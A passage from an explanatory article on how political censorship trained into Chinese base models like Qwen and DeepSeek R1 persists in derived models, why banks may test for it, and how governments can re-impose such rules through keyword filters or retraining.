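AutoTrust's models also kept a relatively large part of the gap, and Leybovich suggests that a layer AutoTrust adds on top of Qwen may contain some of the bias. There is some support for this in Hirundo's own results, where the gap shrank by 56 percent in AutoTrust's 9-billion-weight model, compared with 65 to 82 percent in the four others built on the same Qwen model. If the explanation is right, a later company's training can copy part of a rule into weights that repairing the original model doesn't change, so it is better to remove the rule before building on the model.

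Companies have little reason to look for a problem their customers haven't noticed, but regulated industries may be an exception. In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Gorlla, of the AI company CTGT, says that financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because inherited censorship could skew their work. A bank could lose money if it relied on a model that understated the risks in China's property sector, for example, so it has a reason to pay for testing, which a holiday rental site may not.

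### Putting a rule back

A government can also add restrictions to a model that someone else has uncensored. Microsoft acknowledges that its version of R1 may produce political content that conflicts with local laws, and tells operators to comply with the rules in their region. It also recommends content filters as a general safeguard. A company could put a keyword filter in front of this model, which Microsoft retrained to discuss Tiananmen, and run it as a censored service.

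A state can enforce content rules on a chatbot almost regardless of the original developer's politics. A keyword filter works without access to the weights, so a state can require one around an American or French model as easily as around a Chinese one. If the weights are open, the state can also retrain the model, as the government-funded centre in Hong Kong did with DeepSeek's.

The filter affects only the service that uses it. Someone in the same country who can download the weights and has the hardware to run them can use the model without the filter. A state that wants the rule to reach those people too has to block the download or persuade developers to train the rule into the model before they publish the weights.
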